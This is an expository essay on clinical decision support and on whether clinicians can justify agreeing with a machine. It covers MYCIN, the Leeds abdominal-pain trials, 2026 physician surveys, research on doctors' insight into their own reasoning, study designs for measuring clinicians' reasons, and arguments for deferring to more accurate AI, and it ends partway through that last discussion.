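# Clinical decision support and clinicians' ability to say why they agree with a machine

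## How decision support works and how clinicians reason

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information, a prediction or a recommendation about a particular patient at the time of a decision. The term covers both drug allergy warnings and chatbots that list possible diagnoses. In most uses, the clinician makes the final decision and signs for it. This assumes that the clinician can judge the output, a skill that people acquire by practice and may lose without it. Whether clinicians who use such software can still reach and defend a diagnosis themselves depends partly on what the software does and partly on how clinicians diagnose without it.

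### Four kinds of system

When a doctor orders amoxicillin for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy, a window opens and blocks the order until the doctor cancels it or gives a reason to continue. This is a rule-based alert. Someone wrote the rule in advance ("if the drug is a penicillin and the allergy list contains penicillin, interrupt"), and the software only matches it against the record. The alert appears only after the doctor has chosen a treatment.

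Clinicians usually see a risk score early in a case. Nurses in British hospitals record breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness, and the National Early Warning Score converts the readings into points. A total of seven or more calls for an emergency assessment. The score directs attention to a patient whom nobody may have asked about yet, but it does not give a diagnosis. Newer scores serve the same purpose, using statistical models that draw on far more of the patient's record.

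During a colonoscopy, an image detector analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. Its developers trained it on images in which specialists had marked the polyps. The box appears while the doctor is still looking, so it influences what the doctor notices before they reason about what it might be. A doctor may also take the absence of a box as a sign that the bowel is clear.

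With a language model, the doctor chooses when to ask, either before forming any opinion or after settling on one. For example, a doctor might paste in a summary of a 58-year-old woman with three weeks of fever and a new heart murmur, and ask for likely diagnoses. The model returns a ranked list, with infection of a heart valve at the top and a paragraph of argument under it.

Programs that suggest diagnoses are older than language models, and they may help through more than their suggestions. *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* describes a simulation with 34 London family doctors. Without the software, they reached the right diagnosis in 49.5% of 204 consultations; in a later session with it, they did so in 58.3%. They also recorded about 12 symptoms and signs per patient with the software, compared with fewer than two without it. The software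 may have helped by proposing diseases or by getting doctors to gather and write down more findings. Some of the gain could also be practice, since the session without the software always came first.

### How clinicians reach a diagnosis

An experienced doctor who sees a stripe of blisters along one side of a patient's chest thinks of shingles before asking any questions. From earlier cases, the doctor has learned a pattern of who tends to get the disease, how it begins and what it looks like, which researchers call an illness script. When a new patient fits the pattern, the doctor recalls all of it within seconds. This works well for common diseases in their typical form. The doctor will find it hard to put this reasoning into words, though, because it involved no sequence of steps that he or she could report.

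When no pattern fits, or a mistake would be serious, the doctor works more slowly. For a 24-year-old woman with pain low on the right side of her abdomen, the doctor draws up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings: appendicitis, a pregnancy outside the womb, a twisted ovary, a kidney stone, or something that will settle by itself. Each condition would produce something the doctor can look for. A pregnancy outside the womb would give a positive pregnancy test, so the doctor orders one, and a negative result moves that condition far down the list.

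Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic behind this. The odds of a disease after a finding equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times as common the finding is in people with the disease as in people without it. Suppose one in five such patients has appendicitis, which makes the odds 1 to 4. A sign that is three times as common in appendicitis as in the other conditions moves the odds to 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%. Hardly anyone does this calculation at the bedside, but a doctor who says "that makes appendicitis more likely" is doing a rough version of it.

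In ordinary practice, doctors mix the fast and slow processes. They think of the first candidate diagnoses by recognition, then sort them by testing. A well-known error, premature closure, is stopping at the first candidate that fits. The timing of a machine's answer therefore matters. An alert that follows an order is a check on a decision the doctor has already made. But if doctors see a list of diagnoses before they have thought of any, they take their hypotheses from the list and never find out which ones they would have thought of themselves.

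### Forms of machine explanation

An image detector or a language model computes its output from millions or billions of numerical weights, and a doctor would learn nothing from reading them. Developers therefore add a machine explanation, which is anything a system displays to account for its output. Three forms are common in medicine.

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the result. On a chest X-ray it might highlight the lower left lung, which shows the doctor where to look but not whether the result depended on the area's density, its edge, or a tube lying across it. Some systems instead retrieve past patients with known diagnoses whose images or records the model rates as similar to the new one. The doctor can compare the cases directly, but the model's similarity rating may depend on features that no clinician would care about. A language model can write a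 rationale like one a colleague might give. It generates the rationale word by word, as it does the diagnosis, and nothing in the process guarantees that the stated reasons are the ones that led to the answer.

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. The early warning score described above meets this standard because a nurse can add up the points and see that the breathing rate contributed three of them. Models like this, whose calculation is also their explanation, are readable by design. A heat map over a neural network's output is added afterwards, using a separate calculation that can misdescribe the model while looking plausible. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy developers give up when they choose a readable model, and the answer probably differs between a table of blood results and a moving image. Whether any of these displays improves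 a clinician's judgement is a separate question, because clinicians may find a faithful explanation useless or be persuaded by an unfaithful one.

### MYCIN and the demand for reasons

In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised on serious bacterial infections and the antibiotics to treat them. It used several hundred if-then rules taken from specialists, each with a number for how strongly the conditions supported the conclusion. The program worked backwards from possible conclusions. To decide whether a certain organism was present, it searched for rules that would establish this, then for the facts those rules required, and it asked the doctor for any missing facts.

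When the doctor answered a question by typing WHY, the program showed the rule it was trying to apply, and so the purpose of the question. If the doctor typed HOW after a conclusion, the program showed the rules that had led to it. These explanations were faithful in the strict sense because they recorded the steps the program had taken.

One of MYCIN's rules was not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The program could display that rule as its ground for rejecting the drug, but it did not contain the medical reason, which is that tetracycline stains growing teeth. A doctor deciding whether to make an exception for a dangerous infection needed that reason. A program could therefore fully explain how it reached its output and still leave out the justification, meaning the reasons that support a conclusion whether or not they produced it.

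In a survey that Teach and Shortliffe published in 1981, physicians said the most important thing a computer consultation program needed was the ability to explain its advice. MYCIN never went into routine use, so the survey recorded what physicians expected to need rather than what they had learned from working with such a program.

### The Leeds trials

A group in Leeds, led by the surgeon Tim de Dombal, built a program that calculated probabilities and used it on the wards. Hasman notes in a commentary on the group's work that they chose the "acute abdomen", sudden severe abdominal pain, deliberately. The condition is common, a handful of diseases accounts for nearly all cases, and an operation often shows which diagnosis was right. The doctor filled in a form with the patient's symptoms and signs. The program compared them with the records of earlier patients and used Bayes' rule to give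 a probability for each disease, but it did not give a chain of reasons as MYCIN did.

In the first comparison, on 304 patients in 1971, the program's most probable diagnosis matched the final diagnosis in 91.8% of cases. The most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 79.6%. The clinicians did not see the program's answer, so the comparison did not test whether the program improved their diagnoses.

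In a follow-up study, *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using “Estimates” Provided by Clinicians*, Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues (1972) tested the system on 472 patients. It did better than unaided clinicians when it used frequencies from 600 real patients, but often did worse than them when it used probabilities that six clinicians had estimated. One reading is that the clinicians' estimates were a poor account of whatever they used to make diagnoses. The result does not prove this, because multiplying many estimates together can also magnify small errors in each.

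*Simplified computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Wilson, Horrocks and colleagues, 1975) reports how a simpler version of the system affected staff who had never worked with the old one. Over the first five months, the clinicians' own accuracy, without the computer's answer, rose from 73% to 84%. When the researchers withdrew the computer's feedback, accuracy fell back towards the earlier level.

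The doctors' unaided performance improved while the system ran, then returned to where it had started. This decline was not deskilling in the usual sense of losing an earlier skill through disuse, because the doctors lost only the improvement. Perhaps the feedback had taught them something that needed constant refreshing, or perhaps they took more care over each patient when they knew a computer would check their answer.

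*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports the largest trial of the system, which covered eight centres, more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The trial compared periods before and during the system's use. The accuracy of the first doctor to see the patient rose from 45.6% to 65.3%. Part of that rise came from doctors offering a diagnosis more often. The share of cases in which the first doctor offered none, which counted as an error, fell from 14% to about 2%. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery also fell, from 23.7% to 11.5%.

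In four of the centres the researchers split 112 doctors into groups to see which part of the package did the work.

| What the doctors had | Accuracy of the first diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Baseline, before the trial | 45.7% |
| Structured forms only | 56.7% |
| Forms and computer | 64.8% |
| Forms, computer and feedback on their own results | 68% or higher at every hospital |

More than half of the improvement from baseline to forms plus computer came with the paper form, which told doctors what to ask and examine. Adams and colleagues accepted that the package had created a climate that motivated inexperienced doctors to do the work properly. They also raised the worry that doctors might "fall under the spell" of the computer and lose their own ability to decide, but judged that this had not happened. The trial could not settle this because it measured doctors while they had the system and,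 unlike the 1975 study, had no phase in which the researchers took it away.

Sutton was harsher in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), a review of the field. He criticized poor trial design and selective reporting, and attributed much of the benefit to structured data collection and some of it to feedback. In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989), he tested the program on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. It was right in 48 to 59% of cases, an amended version in 56 to 62%, and the clinicians in 65%. The program had been more accurate than senior surgeons in Leeds but was less accurate than ordinary clinicians in Scotland, so accuracy figures from one hospital should not be assumed to hold at another. Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, found that only two of the seven health districts in north-west England that had taken up the system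 on trial in 1987 still used it routinely after twelve months.

### Use and worry in 2026

Current tools are much more widely used. For its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February. Of those who answered the question on use, 72% had at least one AI tool in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), gives the figure as 81%, which appears to include the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered.

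The most common use, at 39%, was summarising research and standards of care, followed by paperwork. Only 17% used AI to assist diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The figure is higher when the question is worded more broadly. Wyanoke Group's *New Study Finds AI Adoption Accelerating Among Health Care Providers* (2026) reports that about 70% of the more than 600 US health professionals surveyed by the medical publisher Healio use AI, and that 48% of those users use it for clinical decision support, or roughly a third of all respondents.

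The same caution applies to figures on clinicians' fear of losing their skills. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, a news report for *Nature*, wrote that 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worry about this, alongside a Polish study in which experienced endoscopists found fewer growths when working without AI after they had begun using it. The percentages match those in Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), for which the polling firm Ipsos questioned 203 doctors and 152 nurses in March. Samples of that size have a margin of error of six or seven percentage points, even if the online panel behaves like a random sample. Wolters Kluwer also sells UpToDate, a medical reference that clinicians use to check AI answers, so it has a commercial interest in clinicians' doubts about AI.

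Whose skills the respondents had in mind matters more. The Ipsos question, as Wolters Kluwer prints it, was "How concerned are you about deskilling?", which could mean one's own skills or the profession's. The American Medical Association asked physicians separately about trainees and about themselves. It found that 70% were very or somewhat concerned about medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training), but only 28% about themselves. The share worried about their own skills was 35% among those with less than ten years in practice and 21% among those with more than thirty. The association's broadest figure, 88%, includes everyone who was even mildly concerned.

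Physicians, then, mostly expect others to lose skills rather than themselves. They may be right, since a skill built over decades could well last longer than one still being learned, but people are poor judges of their own decline, and a survey cannot show whether these physicians are right. Similarly, 73% of the clinicians in the Ipsos sample felt somewhat or very confident that they could tell whether an AI answer was clinically valid without consulting an outside source, but nobody tested whether they could. About half also wanted a requirement that AI show the detailed reasoning behind its responses, much the same wish that Teach and Shortliffe had recorded 45 years earlier.

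## What it means to be able to say why one agrees

A radiologist reads a CT scan on which software has marked a nodule, a small lump in the lung, as probable cancer. She agrees and signs the report. If a colleague asks why, she might say that the nodule's margin is irregular and that it has grown since last year's scan, or she might say that the software is right in 95% of such cases. Both answers are reasons to believe that the nodule is cancer, but the first is about the patient and the second is about the machine. A colleague who doubts the first can look at the scans, but one who doubts the second has to look at the software's past results.

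Most clinicians in the Ipsos survey said they could judge an AI answer without an outside source. Clinicians who say this are claiming to have reasons about the patient, but a signature does not show whether they do.

### Four ways to agree

Agreement is independent when the radiologist reaches the conclusion from the patient's findings without using the software's answer, usually because she read the scan before the software's marks appeared. Agreement is checked when she sees the answer and then tests it against the findings. She defers when she accepts the answer because of the software's track record. She is rubber-stamping if she has neither checked the case nor formed a reasoned view of the software's reliability.

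| Kind of agreement | Reasons about the patient | Reasons about the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agreement | Yes, formed without the machine's answer, though an expert may struggle to put them into words | Not needed |
| Checked agreement | Yes, tested after seeing the answer | Not needed |
| Deference | None that the agreement rests on | Yes, such as its accuracy in similar patients |
| Rubber-stamping | None | None beyond a general impression |

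The difference affects how much her agreement is worth to anyone else. Suppose the software gives the right yes-or-no answer in 90% of cases and the radiologist, working alone, in 80%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right in 72% of cases and both are wrong in 2%, so when they agree, they are right 72 times out of 74, or about 97% of the time. If she defers to the software, they always agree, and their shared answer is right only 90% of the time. In practice the gain from independent agreement is smaller, because a blurred scan or an unusual tumour can mislead both.

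The value of checked agreement depends on how hard the clinician checks. People tend to interpret new information as supporting the conclusion they already lean towards, and researchers have measured this tendency in physicians. Nurek, Kostopoulou and Hagmayer (2014), in *Predecisional information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments*, studied whether physicians do this by strengthening the leading diagnosis or by weakening its rival. They also noted that an earlier experiment had found less distortion in family doctors than in most other groups. None of this work concerned machine advice, but a machine's answer gives clinicians a leading diagnosis before they start checking, and the same tendency could make a poorly fitting diagnosis seem to fit well.

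Some clinicians barely check a model's output. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians work through complex written cases with several forms of AI support. When the clinicians used a language model freely, they gave it plenty of detail about the patient but skimmed the output, picked out one cue that confirmed what they thought, and moved on. They engaged more closely when the researchers had them write a referral note to a specialist and use it as the prompt, or showed them the model's reasoning as a diagram. The sample is too small to show how common the skimming is. A clinician who skims in this way has a reason about the patient, but chose it because it fitted what they already thought, so the agreement is only slightly better than approval without checking.

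### Understanding why

The philosopher Alison Hills treats understanding why something is so as a set of abilities. Someone who understands can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reasons without being told it, and do the same in a similar case where the reasons, and perhaps the conclusion, are different. Hills developed this account mainly for moral questions, and Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, notes that most recent writers on moral understanding also treat it as a kind of understanding why.

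The account applies easily to medicine. Suppose a specialist tells a student that a nodule is probably cancer because its margin is irregular. If the specialist is right, the student now knows why the nodule is probably cancer. But if the student then sees a nodule with an equally irregular margin that has not changed in five years, he may call it cancer too, because he has been told one reason and doesn't know how strong it is. A doctor who understands would see that the lack of growth makes an aggressive cancer much less likely, and would ask whether the nodule was a scar from an old infection.

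Philosophers disagree about whether this is more than additional knowledge. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, agrees with Hills that it is. An opponent could reply that the doctor just knows more facts than the student, including facts about scars and growth rates. On either view, the student lacks something the doctor has, and changing the case reveals the difference, which is all that a test of clinicians needs to do.

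On this basis, a clinician can say why he or she agrees with a machine's answer about a patient when three things are true:

- The clinician can name the findings that support the answer and say why they favour it over the likely alternatives.
- The clinician can get from those findings to the answer when the machine's answer is not on the screen.
- If one of the findings changes in a way that matters, the clinician's answer changes with it.

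"Able to say why one agrees" describes what a person can do, whereas the four kinds of agreement describe what a person did on one occasion. A radiologist who defers to the software on a busy afternoon may still be able to explain the same scan the next morning, so a single act of deference is no evidence that she has lost the ability. The worry about erosion is that after enough such afternoons she could no longer explain a scan if she had to.

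### Four test cases

A radiologist sees a nodule only after the software draws a box around it. Once she has looked, she can describe the margin, say why it suggests cancer and judge a changed scan correctly. She can therefore say why she agrees with the software, and she has checked its finding herself. Morita argues that we should judge whether someone knows a fact by how they came to believe it, but judge whether someone understands by what they have achieved. By that standard, the radiologist's understanding is no worse because a box drew her eye to the nodule. A hospital that tested only her explanations, however, would not discover that she would have reported a clear lung without the box.

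An expert can recognise a disease without being able to say how. For example, an experienced children's doctor might look at a feverish baby from the doorway, think "this one is really ill", and turn out to be right. If a machine has separately flagged the baby as high risk, the two agree independently, because the doctor reached her conclusion alone and would probably have reached a different one about a baby who looked different. On a strict reading of the definition, she cannot say why she agrees. That reading seems correct, because a colleague could examine only her track record. But she differs from clinicians who rubber-stamp the machine's output, because her judgement, unlike theirs, adds information to the machine's.

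Suppose a junior doctor agrees with a machine that a patient has a clot in the lung. Asked why, he mentions the swollen calf, the recent hip operation and the clear chest X-ray, all of which he read in the machine's written rationale a minute ago. Nobody could tell from his note that he had borrowed these reasons. The next patient is just as breathless but has a fever, a cough and a white patch on the X-ray, and no swelling in the leg. If the doctor still says "clot", he was repeating the reasons without understanding them. If he switches to pneumonia, he now understands them, whether he already did or learned from the machine.

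*A physician defers and cites a validation study.* She says openly that she cannot interpret the scan herself, and that the software did as well as specialists in a trial on patients like hers. She has a good reason to believe that the nodule is cancer but cannot say why it is cancer. Nor should anyone accuse her of rubber-stamping, and there is a way to check, because her reason can face a changed case too. If the hospital buys a different scanner, or the patient is a child and the trial enrolled only adults, she ought to trust the software less. A physician who would cite the same study regardless has stopped reasoning about the machine. (When such trust is justified is a question for the next section.)

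### What doctors' accounts of their own reasons are worth

Psychologists have doubted for decades that people in general, and doctors in particular, can explain their own judgments. Those who fear that clinicians will lose this ability assume that they have it now.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the classic statement that people can be wrong about the reasons for their choices. In one study, 52 passers-by were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it. In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had chosen to influence a later task. Students who had learned "ocean-moon",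 for example, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the word pairs raised the frequency of the intended answers from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons infer what would plausibly have caused such a choice, much as an onlooker would, rather than finding the cause by introspection. Their answers are right when the true cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. If that holds for clinicians, a doctor will readily report that a box on the screen drew her attention, but may not realise that the absence of a box reassured her.

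There are reasons for caution. Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, although they add that their own predictions of those influences were no better than their subjects' reports. Critics later objected to some of the statistics and argued that people do have access to their reasons under some conditions, which researchers should try to identify. Diagnosing a patient is also not much like choosing stockings, because clinicians have trained for years and often have to defend their conclusions aloud.

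Studies of doctors address that last objection. Researchers usually give a doctor a long series of cases in which the findings vary, record the doctor's judgement on each, and calculate the weight for each finding that best predicts the judgements. They then compare these weights with the doctor's own account of what mattered.

Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and colleagues (1983), in *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis*, did this with two rheumatologists judging disease activity in real patients and in patients described on paper. A formula with only three clinical variables accounted for more than 94% of the variation in their judgements. The two doctors' formulas differed markedly, and neither matched what the doctor believed he or she was doing. In a larger study, Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and colleagues (1986), in *Inability of rheumatologists to describe their true policies for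 assessing rheumatoid arthritis*, asked 89 British and Australian rheumatologists how much importance they attached to each variable. The stated weights accounted for only 39% of the variation in the judgements they then made about paper patients.

The most detailed figures concern family doctors. Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, showed 35 doctors from in and around Plymouth 130 invented patients each. All the patients had raised cholesterol, and each was described by 13 pieces of information that the researchers varied almost independently. The doctors marked on a line how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. Afterwards they rated how much each piece of information had counted, from 0 to 10, and said in which direction.

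| Information about the patient | Doctors who said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Doctors whose decisions it measurably pushed that way (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 34 | 31 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| Evidence of arteriosclerosis | 28 | 6 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 |

When doctors said they had ignored something, they usually had, but their claims to have used something were less reliable. The counts in the right-hand column probably exaggerate this gap, since with 130 cases per doctor the analysis could miss a small but real influence. But the gap also appears in the sizes of the weights. The doctors typically rated family history at 7 and cholesterol at 9, as if the two mattered almost equally, while the average weights in their decisions were 0.06 and 0.38.

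Evans and colleagues thought that the doctors knew which risk factors were relevant, but that combining so many in one's head is too hard. Later work hints at what the doctors were reporting instead. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), researchers recorded which information 30 family doctors chose to look at while making prescribing decisions. The doctors' ratings of what had influenced them resembled the pattern of what they had looked at, not of what had affected their decisions. They may have remembered reading about a patient's family history, for example, and inferred that it had influenced them.

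The same researchers showed 32 family doctors a set of prescribing policies, their own and their colleagues', and asked them to pick out their own. This came close to testing whether the doctors knew their reasons but had trouble expressing them as numbers. The doctors were no better at recognising the policy they had stated than the one calculated from their decisions. In *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, a doctoral thesis from the Plymouth group, Harries (1995) rejected the explanations that doctors have insight they cannot state and that the mismatch comes from modelling their thinking with a simple additive formula.

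How much this matters depends on what we want from a clinician's reasons. Suppose a doctor says she prescribed a drug partly because of the patient's family history of heart disease, when that history made no difference to her decision. Her statement is false as a report of how she decided, but it may be quite a good justification, because the family history does raise the patient's risk. Patients and colleagues mostly need the justification. They want to know whether the evidence supports the treatment, and they can check that without knowing how the doctor decided. The definition above therefore does not require clinicians to report the true causes of their agreement, which few people could do reliably.

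Many of the Plymouth doctors, however, would have failed the part of this test about changed findings. Given an otherwise identical patient with a family history, they would have said that the history mattered but prescribed much as before. These doctors worked without any machine, so the skills that AI might erode are already imperfect. A finding that clinicians who use AI give reasons that do not match their decisions would not show the effect of AI unless researchers had also tested clinicians who do not use it.

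### Why experts say less than students

Henk Schmidt and Henny Boshuizen, Dutch researchers on medical expertise, compared how people at different stages of training remember and explain the same clinical case. Beginners don't know enough to say much. Advanced students say the most, tracing each symptom through the underlying physiology. Experienced doctors give shorter explanations than advanced students but make better diagnoses.

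Schmidt and Boshuizen argue that experts condense long chains of cause and effect into a few clinical concepts. Where a student might write that bacteria entered the blood, the body's response widened the blood vessels, blood pressure fell and the heart sped up to compensate, a specialist writes "sepsis". On this theory, the specialist still knows the physiology and can spell it out when a case is odd or a student asks. In *Ontological deskilling*, an essay on expertise in precision medicine, Germenis (2026) similarly describes how disease categories that students first learn as statements become habits of perception, which shape what doctors notice without the doctors attending to them.

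The one-sentence summaries that doctors use to present a patient show a comparable pattern. According to I.M. Matters' *Optimizing clinical reasoning during the diagnostic process* (2025), Bonifacino, a physician at the University of Pittsburgh, and her colleagues compared summaries by experts and novices. The novices listed more of the patient's other illnesses, including irrelevant ones. The experts had presumably already decided what to leave out.

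The length of an explanation is therefore a poor measure of whether someone can give reasons. A scoring scheme that gave a point for every relevant finding would favour advanced students over specialists, and language models over both, because a model can list findings indefinitely. A short answer may come from a doctor who could give the reasons if asked or from one who no longer knows them, and an assessor has to ask a further question to find out which. This will matter for any study that follows clinicians over time, because growing expertise and growing dependence on the machine could both make their explanations shorter.

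### How to measure it

The simplest precaution is to ask clinicians for their conclusion and reasons before showing them the machine's answer. What they write then cannot have come from the machine, so the researcher can tell independent agreement from the other kinds.

Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022), in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, used this order in an experiment with 194 family doctors in England. Each doctor read two short cases, one of chest pain and one of breathlessness, and recorded a diagnosis and how certain they were of it. For one of the two cases, they then saw an alphabetical list of about 20 possible diagnoses. The doctors next read further findings, which fitted the obvious diagnosis but also others. They changed their initial diagnosis in 50% of cases with the list and 47% without it, a difference that could easily be due to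 chance. Their initial certainty mattered more than the list, and the more certain they had been, the less likely they were to change.

Kourtidis and colleagues also suggest that doctors who find their own hypothesis on the machine's list may become surer of it and stop questioning it. A matching second opinion is a good reason to be more confident, but the doctor may then overlook a finding that shows both opinions are wrong. A researcher who records only the first diagnosis would not see this. The experiment did not ask the doctors for their reasons, so it shows how to record independent conclusions but not how to grade explanations.

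A stricter test is to change one finding and see how the clinician responds. The researcher shows a case with the machine's answer and records whether the clinician agrees and why. Some days later, the clinician sees the same case among others, without the machine's answer and with one important detail altered, and judges it as a new patient. This is better than asking "would it matter if the nodule had not grown?", since the Plymouth doctors could have answered that kind of question correctly and still not acted on it. The test detects the junior who has memorised a rationale, and it is fair to the expert who recognises diseases but cannot describe how. Because that expert can pass without explaining anything, the test has to accompany a request for an explanation rather than replace it.

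Researchers can also show clinicians wrong answers with plausible rationales and measure the share they correct, called the catch rate. Some of the machine's answers have to be right, or a clinician who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Even then, catching errors and giving reasons are separate abilities. One doctor may reject a wrong answer because it "feels off", and another may argue fluently for accepting one. Researchers learn the most by collecting both decisions and reasons and checking how often a sound explanation accompanies a sound decision.

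Planting an error also requires agreement on what the error is, which much of medicine lacks. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, studied the treatment of sepsis in intensive care, where guidelines leave considerable doubt about how much fluid to give and when to start drugs that raise blood pressure. They had 25 physicians think aloud while deciding on complex cases with eight kinds of AI information on screen, including unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done, and recommended plans. The researchers could identify from the recordings how a piece of information affected a physician's thinking, such as by resolving a contradiction or bringing up an alternative. Thinking aloud records reasons as they form, which leaves less room for the after-the-fact guesswork that Nisbett and Wilson described. However, speaking may change how people think,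 and a transcript does not show whether their reasons were good.

### The GPT-4 trial and its rubric

The best-known attempt to grade physicians' reasoning with and without a language model is a randomised trial that Goh and colleagues published in 2024. They gave one group of physicians access to GPT-4 through ChatGPT and the other group only conventional resources, such as Google and the reference work UpToDate. Earlier studies had mostly counted correct diagnoses. To grade the reasoning as well, Goh and colleagues adapted structured reflection, an exercise teachers had used to improve diagnosis.

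For each written case, the physicians filled in a grid with the diagnoses they were considering and the findings that supported or opposed each one. Opposing findings included expected signs that the patient did not have, such as a fever in a suspected infection. The physicians then named the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. The grid resembles the assessment section of a clinical note. It rewards considering evidence on both sides, and almost everything in it is a reason about the patient.

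As Germenis summarises the result, physicians with GPT-4 did not do significantly better than those without it, while GPT-4 alone did better than both groups. Commentators have mostly discussed what this means for diagnosis, but it also shows a limit of the rubric. If the model alone could fill in the grid better than the physicians, a physician could have scored higher by copying its entries. A high score in the GPT-4 group would show that the physician had written down good reasons, but not that the physician could have produced them alone or would have noticed if they were wrong. The grid would measure a clinician's own ability only if the clinician filled it in without having seen the model's output.

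A later trial tested management, meaning the choice of tests and treatments, rather than diagnosis. Rahdari and colleagues report that, among 92 practising physicians, those who used GPT-4 alongside conventional resources got higher scores from expert graders than those who used conventional resources alone. The GPT-4 users also spent longer on each case, perhaps because they thought harder about it, or perhaps only because they had more text to read. GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the physicians who used it. GPT-4 is now an old model, so both trials are weak evidence of how current systems would score, but the problem with the rubric grows as models get better at writing reasons.

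Both trials compared groups of physicians over a short period, so neither could show whether physicians' own reasoning changes after months of working with such a tool. No published study appears to have scored clinicians' reasons for agreeing with a machine before and after sustained use. The closest studies measured other abilities. The Leeds group measured the accuracy of doctors' diagnoses before, during and after computer feedback, and the Polish endoscopy study counted the growths that doctors found. These abilities could change separately from the ability to explain a diagnosis. A doctor who has not had to defend a diagnosis for years might still recognise diseases but explain her conclusions less well, and a radiologist might still describe any nodule that the software points out but find fewer on her own.

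A study that could settle the matter would test clinicians before the machine is introduced and again about a year later. In both tests, clinicians would work without the machine, give their reasons, and judge cases whose details had been changed. The study would also need a comparison group that kept working without the machine, because a year of ordinary practice also changes how doctors explain themselves.

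## When following the machine is reasonable and when it is bias

The physician who cited a validation study could not interpret the scan herself. Deference is harder to justify when a clinician has read the scan and disagrees with the software. She then has a reason to follow the software and a reason to follow her own reading, but must choose one treatment.

### The argument for deference

Suppose again that a radiologist working alone is right on 80% of scans, that the software is right on 90%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Over 1,000 yes-or-no scans, they will disagree on 260. The software will be right on 180 of those and the radiologist on 80. Overall, 900 patients get the right answer if she always defers to the software, compared with 800 if she always keeps to her own view.

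To beat 900, she would have to overrule the software selectively and be right more than half the time when she did. People who argue for deference think she usually can't. They argue that the machine is right more often than the clinician about cases of this kind, and that the clinician cannot tell which of its answers are wrong. If both are true, overruling the machine lowers the patient's chance of a correct diagnosis, however sure the clinician feels.

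Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, trace this position to two pairs of writers. Bjerring and Busch hold that a practitioner who takes seriously her duty to form accurate beliefs will align her verdict with that of a superior system, although they worry about the effect on patient-centred medicine. Grote and Berens consider a dermatologist and a skin cancer classifier that disagree with about equal confidence. They think deferring to the classifier would seem reasonable, since it probably learned from the opinions of several experts.

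The GPT-4 trial described earlier gives the argument some support. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. But a written case suits the model, because someone has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant findings. A clinician at the bedside may know something that was never entered into the software, and may well recognize that its answer is wrong.

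Most clinicians say they would not defer to an algorithm that disagreed with them. *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* asked 833 students whose judgement should prevail when a physician and a "well-tested and accurate" algorithm disagree about treatment. Of these, 82.5% agreed that it should be the physician's and 8.4% that it should be the algorithm's. The review *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* counts 18 studies in which majorities of 64% to 86% thought that physicians in this position would keep to their own judgement or ask a senior colleague. Asking a colleague is sensible, but keeping to one's own judgement against a system known to be more accurate needs a justification, which the surveys did not ask respondents to give.

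### Does a better judge's verdict replace one's own reasons?

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's instruction replaces a person's other reasons for acting, rather than being added to them. On his account, an authority is legitimate if people who follow it act on the reasons that apply to them better than they would by judging for themselves. Linda Zagzebski later extended the idea from action to belief. Pozzi and colleagues use a similar definition by Arnon Keren, in which an authority's statement gives the listener a "preemptive reason for disregarding other relevant evidence".

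The radiologist should therefore leave her own impression of a smooth margin out of the decision, because the software has already analysed the same image. Whenever she lets her impression override the software, she replaces a method that is right 90% of the time with one that is right less often. Making an exception when she feels strongly helps only if her strong feelings are a good guide to the software's errors.

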